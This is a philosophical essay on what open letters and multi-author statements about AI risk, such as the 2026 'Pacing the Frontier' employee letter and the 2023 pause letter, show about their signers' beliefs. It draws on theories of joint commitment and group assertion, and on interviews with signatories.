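A paper with many authors resembles, in some ways, both a panel report and an open letter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, considers what might happen if AI systems took over AI research. It uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic acceleration in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and years of progress take months or less. Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio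 and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and academics such as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves.

The Hungarian site Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) said this list of names gave the paper special weight. It also reported that the authors stress they are giving their own opinions, not their employers'. TVN24 likewise wrote that the people from the companies had signed in their own names. This clarification was needed because both outlets introduced Dawn Song, whom the paper lists under the University of California, Berkeley, as Meta's vice-president for AI research, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that Meta itself had signed.

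This disclaimer distinguishes the authors' views from their companies' views, but not from one another's. If Clark speaks for himself and not for Anthropic, he may still think that one paragraph goes too far and have let it pass because he liked the rest. A promise that every author holds every claim would be much stronger than "these are our own opinions", which doesn't imply it. The word "we" doesn't imply it either. Chan and colleagues introduce their main recommendations with "We argue", which describes something the 22 are doing together, and people can argue for a position that some of them accept without believing.

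The wording of particular sentences is a better guide. The abstract describes AI systems as "on track to automate most AI R&D work" in the next few years. A co-author who thought this fairly unhedged prediction was false would have had good reason to object, so its inclusion is decent evidence that most of the co-authors find it at least likely.

They are more guarded about the rest. They write that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously", which someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent could accept as readily as someone who puts it at 60. GovAI, the research organisation where Alan Chan works, wrote instead in its website summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, that "some experts think" full automation could come within the next few years. That wording leaves open how many of these experts are among the authors.

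Other passages report other people's findings. A central question is whether new ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. The paper calls the balance between the two *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The paper cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and calculates that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. An author who privately suspected that *r* was 0.8 could still sign this passage, because it describes what follows if the estimates are right and states plainly that the data are limited.

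They also express doubts. They call the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process "mixed", and they admit that they have no direct evidence on how far slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would hold it back. These passages describe uncertainty about the world, but not how the authors' opinions differ. They could call the evidence "mixed" if all 22 put the chance of an intelligence explosion at about one in three, but also if half thought it nearly certain and the other half thought it remote.

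Beatty and Moore's advice would be easy to follow here. The paper could have included a short table of the twenty-two probabilities, with or without names. If the table had names, readers would learn far more from it than from the author list. But the paper might also lose some of its best-known authors, because if Pachocki gave a high number, newspapers would print it next to "OpenAI", however clearly he had said that he was speaking for himself.

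## Whether the signatories of an open letter form a group

That paper's 22 authors could each ask for changes before it was published, but people who sign an open letter usually can't. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

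The signers say that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI's abilities growing faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore ask the United States government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

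The request begins with "We", which could mean a group with a position of its own, like the poetry group that finds a poem powerful, or just each signatory individually. Margaret Gilbert's conditions for joint commitment give a way to tell which it means.

### The conditions one at a time

People who become jointly committed must openly express their readiness to be committed together. Signers may be expressing only their support for the text. A resident who signs a petition for a bus shelter might have signed even if hers had been the only name. Some signers of the 2026 letter did care whether others signed. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that "demonstrating broad agreement on this statement seems a valuable step", and his signature would have had little point if nobody else had signed. But people often do things because others will, such as going to a party, without becoming jointly committed.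 A campaign that promised to publish nothing until 500 people had signed would come closer to what Gilbert describes, since each signature would then depend on the others.

akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from 28 July, and 267 of them, nearly one in four, were anonymous. The organisers may know who these people are, but the other signers know only that somebody at Google or Anthropic has signed.

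Gilbert's next condition is common knowledge. Once a list is on a public website, all the signers can see who is on it and know that the others can too. But they would also all have to know that the others meant to commit themselves together, and a signature doesn't distinguish this from ordinary support. The list kept changing, too. It had 1,134 signatures in one copy, 1,171 in another and 1,224 when a blogger wrote about it the day after its release, so the early signers can't have known who they were supposedly committing themselves with.

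Mutual obligation is harder to judge. Suppose a signer later tells a Senate committee that the government should leave the pace of AI alone. The other signers would be annoyed, which might suggest that she owed them something. But senators who signed nothing could make much the same complaint, that she publicly backed one policy and then argued against it without explaining why. Her signature alone is enough to explain this complaint. And no one could rebuke an anonymous signer who did the same, because nobody would recognise her.

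The letter fits worst with the rule that no one can withdraw alone. Somebody who regrets signing an open letter can ordinarily email the organisers and ask them to remove her name. She doesn't need permission from the thousand other signatories, and she couldn't ask them all because 267 are anonymous. Newspapers may keep reporting that she signed, which is embarrassing but doesn't put her under any obligation. Gilbert does allow parties to leave alone if they have a special understanding that they may, and one could say that every open letter comes with such an understanding. But if everyone is free to leave at any time, little distinguishes one joint commitment from a thousand personal ones.

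### Agreeing by keeping quiet

Gilbert thinks that people can become jointly committed without saying anything, because others may reasonably take their silence as agreement. In *Joint Commitment, Coercion and Freedom in Science*, Bouvier (2009) examined how this worked among scientists. He starts from L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief, which comes over a person, and acceptance, which a person chooses. Around 1930, young physicists came to Copenhagen and Göttingen to learn quantum mechanics. Most of them wanted to calculate results, and they picked up the official interpretation of the theory without much thought. If they had also studied with Schrödinger, who held a rival interpretation, they would have had to weigh the two and choose.

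In September 1927, Niels Bohr gave a lecture in Como on his principle of complementarity. According to the historian Mara Beller, whom Bouvier follows, Bohr wanted to present the ideas of the whole Copenhagen group, though nobody had authorized him to speak for it. Werner Heisenberg and Wolfgang Pauli didn't object in public, so other physicists took the principle to be the group's view. Letters and papers from the time show that some members, Heisenberg in particular, did not accept it. A month later in Brussels, Heisenberg and Max Born announced that "we regard quantum mechanics as a complete theory", and Bohr kept quiet.

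On Gilbert's account, the silence committed them all in both cases. Bouvier agrees that they probably felt bound, but thinks the speakers more or less forced the others into it. He contrasts them with the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Marcel Mauss, who signed a joint memoir in 1903, very probably after discussing it at length.

He also argues that many commitments that look joint bind only one side. The economist Ludwig von Mises rejected his former student Fritz Machlup for years because Machlup had publicly disagreed with him. Mises evidently thought Machlup was committed to Mises's principles, but there is no sign that Mises felt committed to them *with* Machlup. Machlup seems to have learned what Mises expected of him only when Mises reproached him. In a later article, *Passive Consensus and Active Commitment in the Sciences* (2010), Bouvier argues that scientists struggle to meet even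 a weak version of Gilbert's common knowledge condition, and he seriously doubts that implicit joint commitments are possible.

Open letters avoid the problem at Como because people have to act to get onto the list and can't be included just for keeping quiet. But an active commitment can still be purely personal. Bouvier thinks a manifesto comes closest to an explicit contract when all the members of a group vote on what it says, and the people who signed in July 2026 did not vote on anything.

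They might also have felt pressure from above, as Machlup did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter with several of the company's co-founders, and 533 of the first 1,134 signatures came from Anthropic employees. A junior engineer there could have concluded that her bosses expected her to sign. None of the published comments mention such pressure, though people who feel pressured to sign seldom say so in a comment. Many of the anonymous signers also work at Anthropic, and signing anonymously would have done little to please their bosses.

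### Scattered scientists

Gilbert has also argued that joint commitments slow science down because scientists who are party to them feel obliged not to question the shared view. She thinks this is why outsiders so often bring about change. Line Edslev Andersen, a philosopher in Brussels, offered the simpler explanation that outsiders see problems differently because they were trained differently. Gilbert replied that if two people can form a collective belief by agreeing that it's a lovely day, scientists must form many when they talk about their work.

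In *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, Andersen (2017) accepted Gilbert's joint commitment account of group belief for research teams but not for whole scientific communities. She pointed out that Gilbert's examples all involved small groups, such as a student talking to a teacher or people at a meeting of a literary society. A scientific community is too scattered to form a joint view so casually, and it usually has no reason to. If a claim matters to a whole field, the experts will normally have tested it until most of them agree, and everyone else will believe it because the experts do. Since they already share the belief, it is unclear why they would also jointly commit themselves to it.

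Andersen makes an exception for consensus conferences. In 1994, the U.S. National Institutes of Health held one on how to diagnose and treat ulcers, which some doctors now believed were caused by bacteria. Twenty-two researchers with different views gave presentations, the audience commented, and a neutral panel of fourteen then wrote a statement. Doctors needed an answer because patients were waiting for treatment. Andersen finds it plausible that members of the wider medical research community also expressed their willingness, most of them tacitly, to let the statement stand as their view for the time being.

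This seems generous. A researcher who was on holiday that week and never heard about the conference hasn't expressed anything, even tacitly, and counting her as willing would repeat what happened to Heisenberg at Como. But the example is a useful comparison for open letters. The employees who signed in 2026 had the motive that scattered scientists usually lack, because they wanted a government to hear one clear request. They had no equivalent of the conference, with its presentations, open discussion and neutral panel.

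K. Brad Wray, whom Andersen discusses, thinks that a collection of people can hold a view of its own only if its members depend on one another to reach a goal, as the organs of a body do. The few people who wrote the letter and collected the signatures probably depended on one another in this way. A team of colleagues who argued over the text and decided to sign together might have too. The other signatories agreed to the same words on their own.

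### One assertion or a thousand

Even if the signers aren't jointly committed, they might still be saying something together. *Group Assertions and Group Lies* (Marsili 2023) starts from Jennifer Lackey's distinction between two kinds of group assertion. In a coordinated assertion, the members coordinate their individual acts to convey a message, as two scientists do when they write an article together. In an authority-based assertion, a spokesperson with the authority to speak for the group on some subject conveys the message for it. Kirk Ludwig calls the spokesperson a proxy and the group the principal.

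Marsili thinks Lackey's definitions are too broad. He imagines a company, Nicotella, that knows the battery in its new e-cigarette can explode. In its advertisements, the company says only that the smoke is safe, hoping customers will think the whole device is. On Lackey's definition, Nicotella has asserted that the e-cigarette is safe, because that is what it meant to convey, but Marsili says it has only implied this. For him, asserting a claim means stating it explicitly, presenting it as true and taking responsibility for it. Taking responsibility means having to give reasons if challenged and being open to criticism if the claim turns out to be false.

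The 2026 letter contains assertions and a request. By signing, an engineer asserts that there is a real risk of AI outrunning human control, and an official may ask her why she thinks so. The request can't be true or false, but the official can still ask whether she means it. Some signers may hope that politicians will hear a call to slow down immediately, but none of them asserted that by signing.

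An open letter with a thousand signatures could be one assertion made jointly by a thousand people or a thousand separate assertions of the same thing. In a footnote, Marsili mentions Deborah Tollefsen's distinction between demonstrators who shout a slogan in unison, performing many speech acts at once, and two co-authors of an article, who perform a single one together. The other demonstrators can keep shouting if one goes home, but the article can't go out as joint work if one co-author refuses to publish. Signing an open letter is more like shouting the slogan, because each signature is complete without the others.

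The difference matters most to signers who don't believe the text. Helen, one of the four engineers who told the council that a bridge had a cracked beam, was almost sure the beam was sound and signed only to get it inspected. If the four had met as a committee and settled on that claim, she could say that the committee had asserted it, just as an outvoted member of a hiring committee can accept its letter to the dean. But if each engineer made a separate assertion, then Helen said the beam was cracked while thinking it wasn't. On Marsili's view that is a lie, even though she wasn't certain. He also thinks a person can lie without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a robber caught on a security camera is lying if he denies he was there, even if he knows nobody will believe him and only wants lower bail.

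An open letter also has no spokesperson unless the signers appoint one. Marsili uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the person who chooses the words and the person who answers for them. The organisers of an open letter choose its words, and the signers answer only for those words. When Dan Hendrycks talked to reporters about the 2023 statement, he was speaking for himself and his organisation. Bruce Schneier, who had signed the one-sentence statement, hadn't authorised Hendrycks to explain it for him.

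### What the signers wrote beside their names

The organisers of the 2026 letter let signers publish comments, which they labelled as personal and not necessarily the view of any company. The copy by akrolsmir has 70 comments. Only about 6 per cent of the signers had written one, and those with strong or unusual opinions may have been the most likely to comment. The comments are still far better evidence of what the commenters think than their signatures alone.

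Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

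Others are much calmer. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are most likely, but that the chance of catastrophe is high enough to prepare for. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the present pace is dangerous, but calls having the option to slow down a "no-brainer". Dawn Song of Meta describes pacing as "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary, and wants the tools built before a crisis because nobody could design them well during one.

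Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, is at the opposite end from Gao. He expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks it "could do more harm than good if done without proper care". He signed because he would rather anyone who does attempt it research and plan it first. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he is wary of what any government might do with such powerful technology.

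The Decoder concluded from comments like these that "signing doesn't mean agreement". Gao and Sawyer do disagree about whether to slow down, but they agree on the request. Both want somebody to work out how pacing could be done, Gao because he wants to do it soon and Sawyer because he fears that others will do it badly.

A few comments raise doubts about the request itself. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right thing for the government to try to pace, though he thought the idea deserved serious consideration. Lauren Deason of Meta said people would need much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI development means, and she supports international cooperation to define it. Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes slowing down to mean moving more research into safety, not doing less research. Gao has something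 else in mind. It is doubtful that these signers are all asking for the same thing, even though they endorse the same words.

If the signers were jointly committed, we would expect them to mark their disagreements with one another, as a member of the poetry group does when she says "personally, I never liked it". The label on the comments only distinguishes the signers' views from those of their employers. Nobody seems to have felt that Sawyer needed Gao's permission to say what he did, or needed to apologize for it.

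### Employees and their companies

The signers gave their employers' names, but the companies themselves did not sign. Two of them issued statements, which the blogger thezvi quotes and describes as endorsements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic began its statement with "We support this petition" and mentioned that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI said it believes that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hopes to contribute to work led by the U.S. government on tools for doing so. In the passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI supports what the employees asked for but does not say that it supports their letter.

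A press office can speak for its company, so its statements are authority-based assertions. Employees who sign a letter can't speak for the company, however many of them sign. The first 1,134 signatures included 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, among them Meta AI's chief scientist. But neither company had taken a position when *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and Google had not immediately replied. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, signed partly out of worry that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", so it would be strange to read his signature as Google's.

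Amodei's case is less simple, because a chief executive often does speak for his company. His signature alone would not have shown whether he was committing Anthropic or only himself. The company's statement settled that question, but it doesn't show what the thousands of Anthropic employees who didn't sign believe, since a company can support a petition that many of its staff have never read.

### Ending a silence

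Even if signing doesn't turn people into a group, it can change what they know about one another. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety gave a similar reason in the preamble to its 2023 statement.

Both aimed to end the silence that arises when people underestimate how many others share their worry. Suppose eight of the ten engineers on a team are worried about a product, but each of the eight thinks that hardly anyone else is. Each would tell the manager if she expected at least four colleagues to back her up. She doesn't expect that, so she says nothing, and the others take her silence as a sign that she isn't worried.

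Telling each of them privately might not be enough, as with the office that closed early on Friday, but a list of eight names on the noticeboard would end the silence. Anonymous signatures raise the count, if people trust whoever did the counting, but they help less because the engineer still doesn't know which of her colleagues will back her up.

Jeff Klingner of Google hopes for something similar on a much larger scale. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, and in China and the United States, see that "all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down". But the list can't make that common knowledge, because not all the signers think so. Hadfield doesn't think we need to slow down yet, and Sawyer has doubts about trying. Schulman is more careful and speaks only of a *possible* need for coordination.

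A list can end a silence only if people believe the signatures are sincere. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that a colleague is worried about AI, and then you see her name on the letter. If half of all worried employees sign but only one in a hundred of the others do, you should be about 96 per cent sure that she is worried. If instead a quarter of the unworried employees sign, perhaps because it looks good or their friends have signed, you should be only about 46 per cent sure. If worried and unworried employees are equally likely to sign, your estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

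Critics of such letters often say that the signers have ulterior motives. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google who signed, answers the charges that AI companies want regulations that will keep out competitors and that they are advertising how powerful their products are. He says he signed because "I agree with the statement", and he believes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that some critics prefer to look for hidden motives because it would disturb them to learn that people really think things are this serious. He may be right about that, but it doesn't show that the critics are wrong. His testimony about the signers he knows is better evidence, though it covers only a few of more than a thousand people.

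How sincere the signers must be depends on what the list is for. They have to be worried if the aim is to let worried people find one another, but if the aim is to coordinate, it may be enough that they will act on the text. A manager who privately thinks the risk is tiny but would help to build the tools, because she accepts the risk as a premise for planning, is as useful to Schulman's project as one who is very worried about it.

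Doubts about the signers' sincerity can weaken a letter even when they are unfounded. An anonymous signer from Anthropic wrote that many politicians still seem to think the claims about AI's capabilities "might be marketing". Suppose O'Callahan is right and every signer is sincere, and one senator knows this. If she thinks her colleagues see the letter as a sales pitch, she will still expect them to do nothing, and she may decide not to speak up alone.

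## What signatories of the 2023 pause letter believed, and whether they had to

O'Callahan could vouch only for the signers he knew. Three years earlier, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had written to signatories of a different letter, the "pause letter", and asked them directly about their beliefs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, had published that letter on 22 March 2023, about two months before the statement on extinction risk. The Institute asked AI companies to go six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wrote that the companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. More than 50,000 people signed in under two months.

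For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) began by emailing the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public. They added nearly every early signatory from MIT, because a message from another MIT address was sure to reach them. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories and offered online forms to people who had no time to talk. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, working researchers, law professors and chief executives.

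### Why they signed

Almost none of the signatories had much hope that the companies would pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, doubted that anyone who signed expected it. A large majority also didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the Future of Life Institute was asking for the wrong thing and for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

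People can want something without expecting to get it. A worker who asks for a £5,000 rise may expect £2,000 and still want the full amount. Some interviewees wanted a pause without expecting one. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to let everybody "breathe a bit". Perilli, however, told Struckman he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, which seems to contradict the letter he had signed. He was discussing regulation at the time, so perhaps he meant that he didn't want them to stop for good.

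They signed mostly for the effect they hoped the letter would have. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said the companies were unlikely to pause, partly because they didn't trust one another to do the same. Reiner thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since an executive who wants to delay a product can point to it when shareholders complain. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was trying to reach governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," he said. "Regulators will." Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave predictably in new situations, would have been happy with the public attention even if nobody paused.

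They also worried about different things. James Koppel, a software specialist, worried mainly about human extinction, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it would be reason enough not to build a powerful system. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and talked about fraudulent emails and political polarisation. Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of people in poor countries who screen violent posts for social media companies. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Andrew Barto, who three years later co-wrote the paper on automating AI research with 21 others, complained about careless engineering, pointing out that civil engineers don't simply build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it.

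According to Struckman and Kupiec, every signatory who replied thought that AI companies were moving too fast, and none thought the free market alone could be trusted to deal with AI. Rosman said that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this, but he had weighed it up and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

### How much the study can show

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for an undergraduate-style course project, without peer review, and they acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. About a quarter of the 143 people they emailed replied. Suppose 40 of the 143 had serious doubts about the letter, and 20 of these replied because they were keen to explain themselves, while only 17 of the other 103 replied. Doubters would then make up more than half of the contributors but only 28 per cent of the people contacted. The sample could also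 underrepresent doubters, since people embarrassed by having signed might prefer not to discuss it.

The early signatories' reasons may also tell us little about the 50,000 people who signed later, because the Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the letter. Struckman and Kupiec give few numbers for their main findings, so a reader can't tell whether "almost none" means one person or four.

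The interviewees may also have misremembered what they believed when they signed, since most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after critics had spent weeks attacking the letter. By then it was easier to say "I never expected a pause" than "I thought it would work." The interviewees also read and approved what the students wrote about them, which makes misquotation unlikely but gave them a chance to make their reasons sound better.

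These problems matter if one wants to know what proportion of the signatories believed the letter, but much less if one wants to know whether all of them did. Vardi's account of his signature is enough to show that not all of them did.

### The letter about the origins of COVID-19

In May 2021, eighteen scientists published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Investigate the origins of COVID-19* (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that an accidental release from a laboratory and a natural jump from animals to people "both remain viable" as explanations of the pandemic. They criticised a World Health Organization report for not giving the two theories balanced consideration. The WHO had called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely". Zimmer and Gorman (2021) reported in the New York Times that the eighteen didn't favour either explanation.

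Some of them soon had to repeat this. David Relman of Stanford, who had organised the letter with Jesse Bloom and Alina Chan, told a *Nature* reporter, "I am not saying I believe the virus came from a laboratory." Ralph Baric, one of the world's leading coronavirus experts, told the *New Yorker* that the virus's genetic sequence "really points to a natural-origin event from wildlife". Hiltzik (2021) collected these remarks in a newspaper column arguing that there was no evidence at all for a laboratory leak. Although he had an obvious interest in quoting the doubters, these are their own words.

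Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Arizona, also signed. When the letter came out, the Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that he had considered both a lab leak and a natural origin since the start of the pandemic and was still open to both. In an opinion piece for the same newspaper, *I called for more research on the COVID 'lab leak theory'* (2023), he wrote that in 2021 he had thought a leak was plausible but a natural origin was "considerably more likely". The two accounts are consistent, because someone who puts the chance of a leak at 20 per cent is open to both explanations but thinks a natural origin is much more likely.

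Still, Worobey was writing after he had spent much of the intervening time gathering evidence for a natural origin, which may have coloured his memory. He had put aside his other research to test whether the pandemic began at the Huanan market in Wuhan, and found that the earliest known patients, even those with no known connection to the market, lived closer to it than chance could explain. He did some of this work with Kristian Andersen, a virologist who hadn't signed the letter. In 2021 Andersen had told Hiltzik that both explanations were possible but "not equally likely". If Worobey remembers correctly, he held the same view when he signed.

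Nothing suggests that any of the eighteen disbelieved what they signed. A scientist could sincerely call both explanations viable whether she put the chance of a leak at 10 per cent or 90, though some readers misread the letter as support for the leak. By contrast, Vardi and Baeza-Yates signed the pause letter even though they thought it was largely wrong.

### Is signing something you don't believe like lying?

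There is a simple argument that Vardi and Baeza-Yates shouldn't have signed:

1. To sign a text is to assert what it says.
2. People should assert only what they believe.
3. So people should sign only what they believe.

Taken strictly, the conclusion would stop almost anyone from signing anything longer than a paragraph, because they would usually have written some sentence differently. A more reasonable version requires signers to believe only the main claims. Under that version, Rosman could sign, but Vardi could not unless the lines he agreed with were the main claims.

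Philosophers disagree about the second premise. Timothy Williamson thinks people should assert only what they know, and Kent Bach thinks belief is enough. Jennifer Lackey thinks people may sometimes assert a claim they don't believe, provided that it is reasonable to believe and they assert it for that reason. Suppose a doctor has read a frightening story about a vaccine and can't stop thinking it's dangerous, although she knows the evidence shows it's safe. It seems right for her to tell her patients that it's safe, because they want to know what the evidence supports and her fear would only mislead them.

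This exception doesn't apply to Baeza-Yates. The doctor distrusts her own fear and defers to the evidence, but Baeza-Yates seems to have thought, on reflection, that the Institute's reasons were bad.

### Scientists who publish what they doubt

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, reject the rule for much of science. They discuss "public avowals", their term for the claims scientists make when announcing results to other scientists, for example in journals and at conferences. They don't say whether public avowals are assertions. If public avowals are assertions, the second premise is false. If they aren't, a person can publish a claim under her name without asserting it, which counts against the first premise.

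Dang and Bright imagine a scientist, Zahra, whose new hypothesis would be an important breakthrough if it were true. She tests it carefully for months. She knows that most existing research is against it and that it will need many more studies. She doesn't fully believe it, but she argues for it in a paper anyway. The reviewers are sceptical too, but they recommend publication because she did the work well. Later studies show that she was wrong. Dang and Bright think that everyone behaved as they should. Zahra is much like Ellie, the entomologist who championed a theory about moths that she thought was probably false.

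Their historical case is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912, Bragg argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays were made of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought they were pulses in the ether, a substance that supposedly filled space. Bragg's main critic, Charles Barkla, had results that Bragg's theory couldn't explain. In 1912 an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which wouldn't happen if they were particles of the kind Bragg described. Three years later Bragg won the Nobel Prize for work on X-rays and crystals.

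Barkla had experimented with low-energy X-rays, which behaved like waves, and Bragg with high-energy ones, which seemed to hit things as particles would. Their conclusions were incompatible, and both were wrong. But according to Dang and Bright, physicists would not have learned that the way one produces X-rays affects their energy if both men had not published.

The case is weaker as an example of publishing without belief. Dang and Bright rely on a private 1910 letter in which Bragg called his theory the best model available and added, "I have no right to claim more." Bragg may still have believed the theory, though not dogmatically. He also hedged in public, writing for instance that the experimental proof he claimed for gamma rays "almost surely" held for X-rays too.

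Their general argument doesn't depend on Bragg. In fields where the work is hard and the data are limited, many published findings turn out to be false. A scientist who knows this should take it into account when judging her own findings. Suppose only one in twenty of the new hypotheses in Zahra's field is true, and her experiment would support a true hypothesis 80 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. If a thousand hypotheses were tested this way, the experiments would support 40 true ones and about 48 false ones. Even after a successful experiment, Zahra should think her hypothesis slightly more likely to be false than true.

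If journals required belief, they would have to reject Zahra's paper and accept an identical one from a colleague who had never heard of these figures or who thought they didn't apply to him. Dang and Bright find this absurd, writing that "false ideology or absurd arrogance should not be a prerequisite for inquiry." They suggest a looser standard, under which a scientist may put forward a conclusion if her own study and the earlier work her field expects her to consult would together justify her in believing it. Zahra meets this standard only if she needn't take the whole literature into account, since most of it is against her conclusion.

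The argument is convincing for research papers, but Dang and Bright say clearly that it doesn't cover what scientists tell policymakers and the public, such as IPCC reports, which they think should meet a different standard. The pause letter's signatories were addressing companies, regulators and the public, so Vardi can't appeal to Zahra's case.

The reasons for leniency toward Bragg also don't apply to the signatories. Other physicists could repeat his experiments, and one of them eventually settled the matter. He gave them his evidence along with his conclusion, so his private doubts mattered little. A signature comes with no data, and hardly anyone checks up on it afterwards.

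Papers reach the public too. A medical ethicist, commenting on the paper at Psychiatry at the Margins, complained that the boundary between the two kinds of statement is increasingly "porous" because claims made to scientists spread quickly to popular publications. The *Science* letter is an example. Relman told Stanford Magazine (*Germ Theories*, 2021) that he had wanted a journal that speaks directly to his colleagues. He then learned that no other letter in *Science* had ever attracted so many mentions on social media. This wider audience is a reason for scientists to be more careful in journals, but it doesn't justify being less careful in a letter to the government.

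### Signing as endorsement

A better defence of the signatories is that they did not assert the letter at all. Perhaps signing is more like voting. Someone who votes for a party with forty policies may dislike five of them, and nobody thinks she has lied. Rosman describes signing in much this way. On this view, a signer only endorses the text, and she is sincere if she supports it on balance.

General agreement with a letter is a good basis for signing a request, since backing a call for a pause only requires wanting the pause, or at least thinking that calling for it is a good idea. It is a weaker basis for signing claims of fact. If a structural engineer signs a letter saying that a bridge is cracked, people will expect her to have grounds for thinking so, and "I agreed with the letter on average" would be a poor answer to a question about the crack. In Neri Marsili's terms, she has presented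 the claim as true and taken responsibility for it. The pause letter contained both a request and claims of fact. A computer scientist who signed it could reasonably say that he only backed the request, but people would still expect him to answer for the claim that nobody can reliably control the newest systems.

Endorsement also doesn't account for everyone who signed the letter despite being unhappy with it. It fits Rosman, who mostly agreed, but it's hard to see what Baeza-Yates endorsed, since he rejected both the request and the reasons. He told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter had "a potential for public impact" because of who else was signing. He apparently wanted the impact and put up with the text, much like Helen, who signed the engineers' letter to embarrass the council. If wanting a text to get attention counted as endorsing it, the public could learn almost nothing from a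 signature about what the signer thinks of the text.

### The reader who has only the names

Rosman said "obviously" nobody agrees with everything they sign. That may be obvious to professors, who get a lot of requests to sign things. Readers could allow for the custom of signing without full agreement, just as they allow for exaggeration in a job reference, but only if they knew about it too.

Suppose Nadia, a bus driver, reads about the pause letter in the newspaper. She can't judge whether anyone could control a more powerful version of GPT-4, so she relies on the names because she has nothing else to go on. A computer scientist who doubts the letter can ignore the names and examine the claims, and if she knows Vardi, she can ask him what he meant. Nadia can't even tell how much to discount the names, because she doesn't know how many signers are like Koppel, who meant it, and how many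 are like Vardi. In an article for Nautilus, Dang and Bright acknowledge that many people expect researchers at least to believe what they publish. Nadia presumably expects the same of people who sign a public warning.

The signers can reply that the letter may have led Nadia to a true belief. If she came away from the newspaper thinking that a lot of AI experts believe the companies are moving too fast, she was right about everyone who answered the students, including Vardi. If he had refused to sign, she would have had one less reason to believe it. She would be wrong only if she concluded that the experts expected a catastrophe or a pause. A signer can't control which conclusion she draws, but he may think that getting the rough message across is worth the risk of misleading her.

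That reply has some force, because if experts waited until they agreed on every line, the public might never hear from them. But Vardi had options besides signing without comment and saying nothing. As a well-known professor, he would have had little difficulty getting his own warning published. He could also have asked the organisers to add a line beside his name, as some signers of "Pacing the Frontier" later did. He did explain himself to Struckman and Kupiec, but far fewer people read student papers than newspapers.

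So the simple argument needs a weaker conclusion. An expert who signs a letter to the public should believe its main factual claims about her own subject and want what it asks for, or say publicly which parts she rejects. She doesn't need to agree with every sentence, or be certain of a claim that the organisers worded as a possibility.

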